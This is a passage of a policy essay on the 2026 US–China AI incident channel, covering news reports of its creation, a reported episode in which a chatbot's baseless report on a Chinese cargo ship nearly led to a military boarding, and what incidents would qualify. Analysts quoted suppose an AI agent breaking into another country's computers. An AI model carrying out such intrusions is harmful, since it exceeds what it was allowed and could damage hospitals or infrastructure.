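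Private messages also leak, as the Chinese remarks in Geneva did. A government that receives a private admission can publish it whenever it thinks it would gain from a public quarrel, so the attacker is relying on a rival's discretion when that rival has most reason to be angry.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an official channel for some of these messages. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

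A near miss may have hastened the agreement. According to Huxiu, CNN reported on 18 September that during the war with Iran that spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Two days after the story appeared, American and Chinese negotiators talked for eight hours in New York. Neither government has connected the two events, and the Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's story.

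Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

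Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that the written statements issued after the talks do not mention this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI "under human control". The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

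Analysts mostly expect the channel to handle accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also counts deliberate attacks that use AI as possible incidents. According to Huxiu, the two sides still disagree about who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security.

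A sabotaged training run would not qualify under most of these definitions, because it harms nobody physically, the company may not report it, and the saboteur may not have used AI. But the channel could still help clear up mistaken suspicions. If an American run failed and investigators found a Chinese intruder, Washington could ask Beijing about it before accusing anyone.

Beijing's answer would be useful only if Washington had some reason to believe it. If Beijing denied responsibility whenever it was innocent, any refusal to comment would sound like a confession. Both governments want to keep the option of covert operations, so neither is likely to promise truthful answers about them. They could keep the channel credible by using it only to report their own accidents and leaving accusations to diplomats.

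In Syria in 2018, Russian officers disowned the Wagner contractors over a telephone line, and American forces then attacked the contractors. A denial on such a channel can make it harder for a state to object to what follows. If Beijing told Washington that an AI agent attacking American networks was not Chinese, it would have little ground for complaint when American hackers destroyed the servers running the agent.
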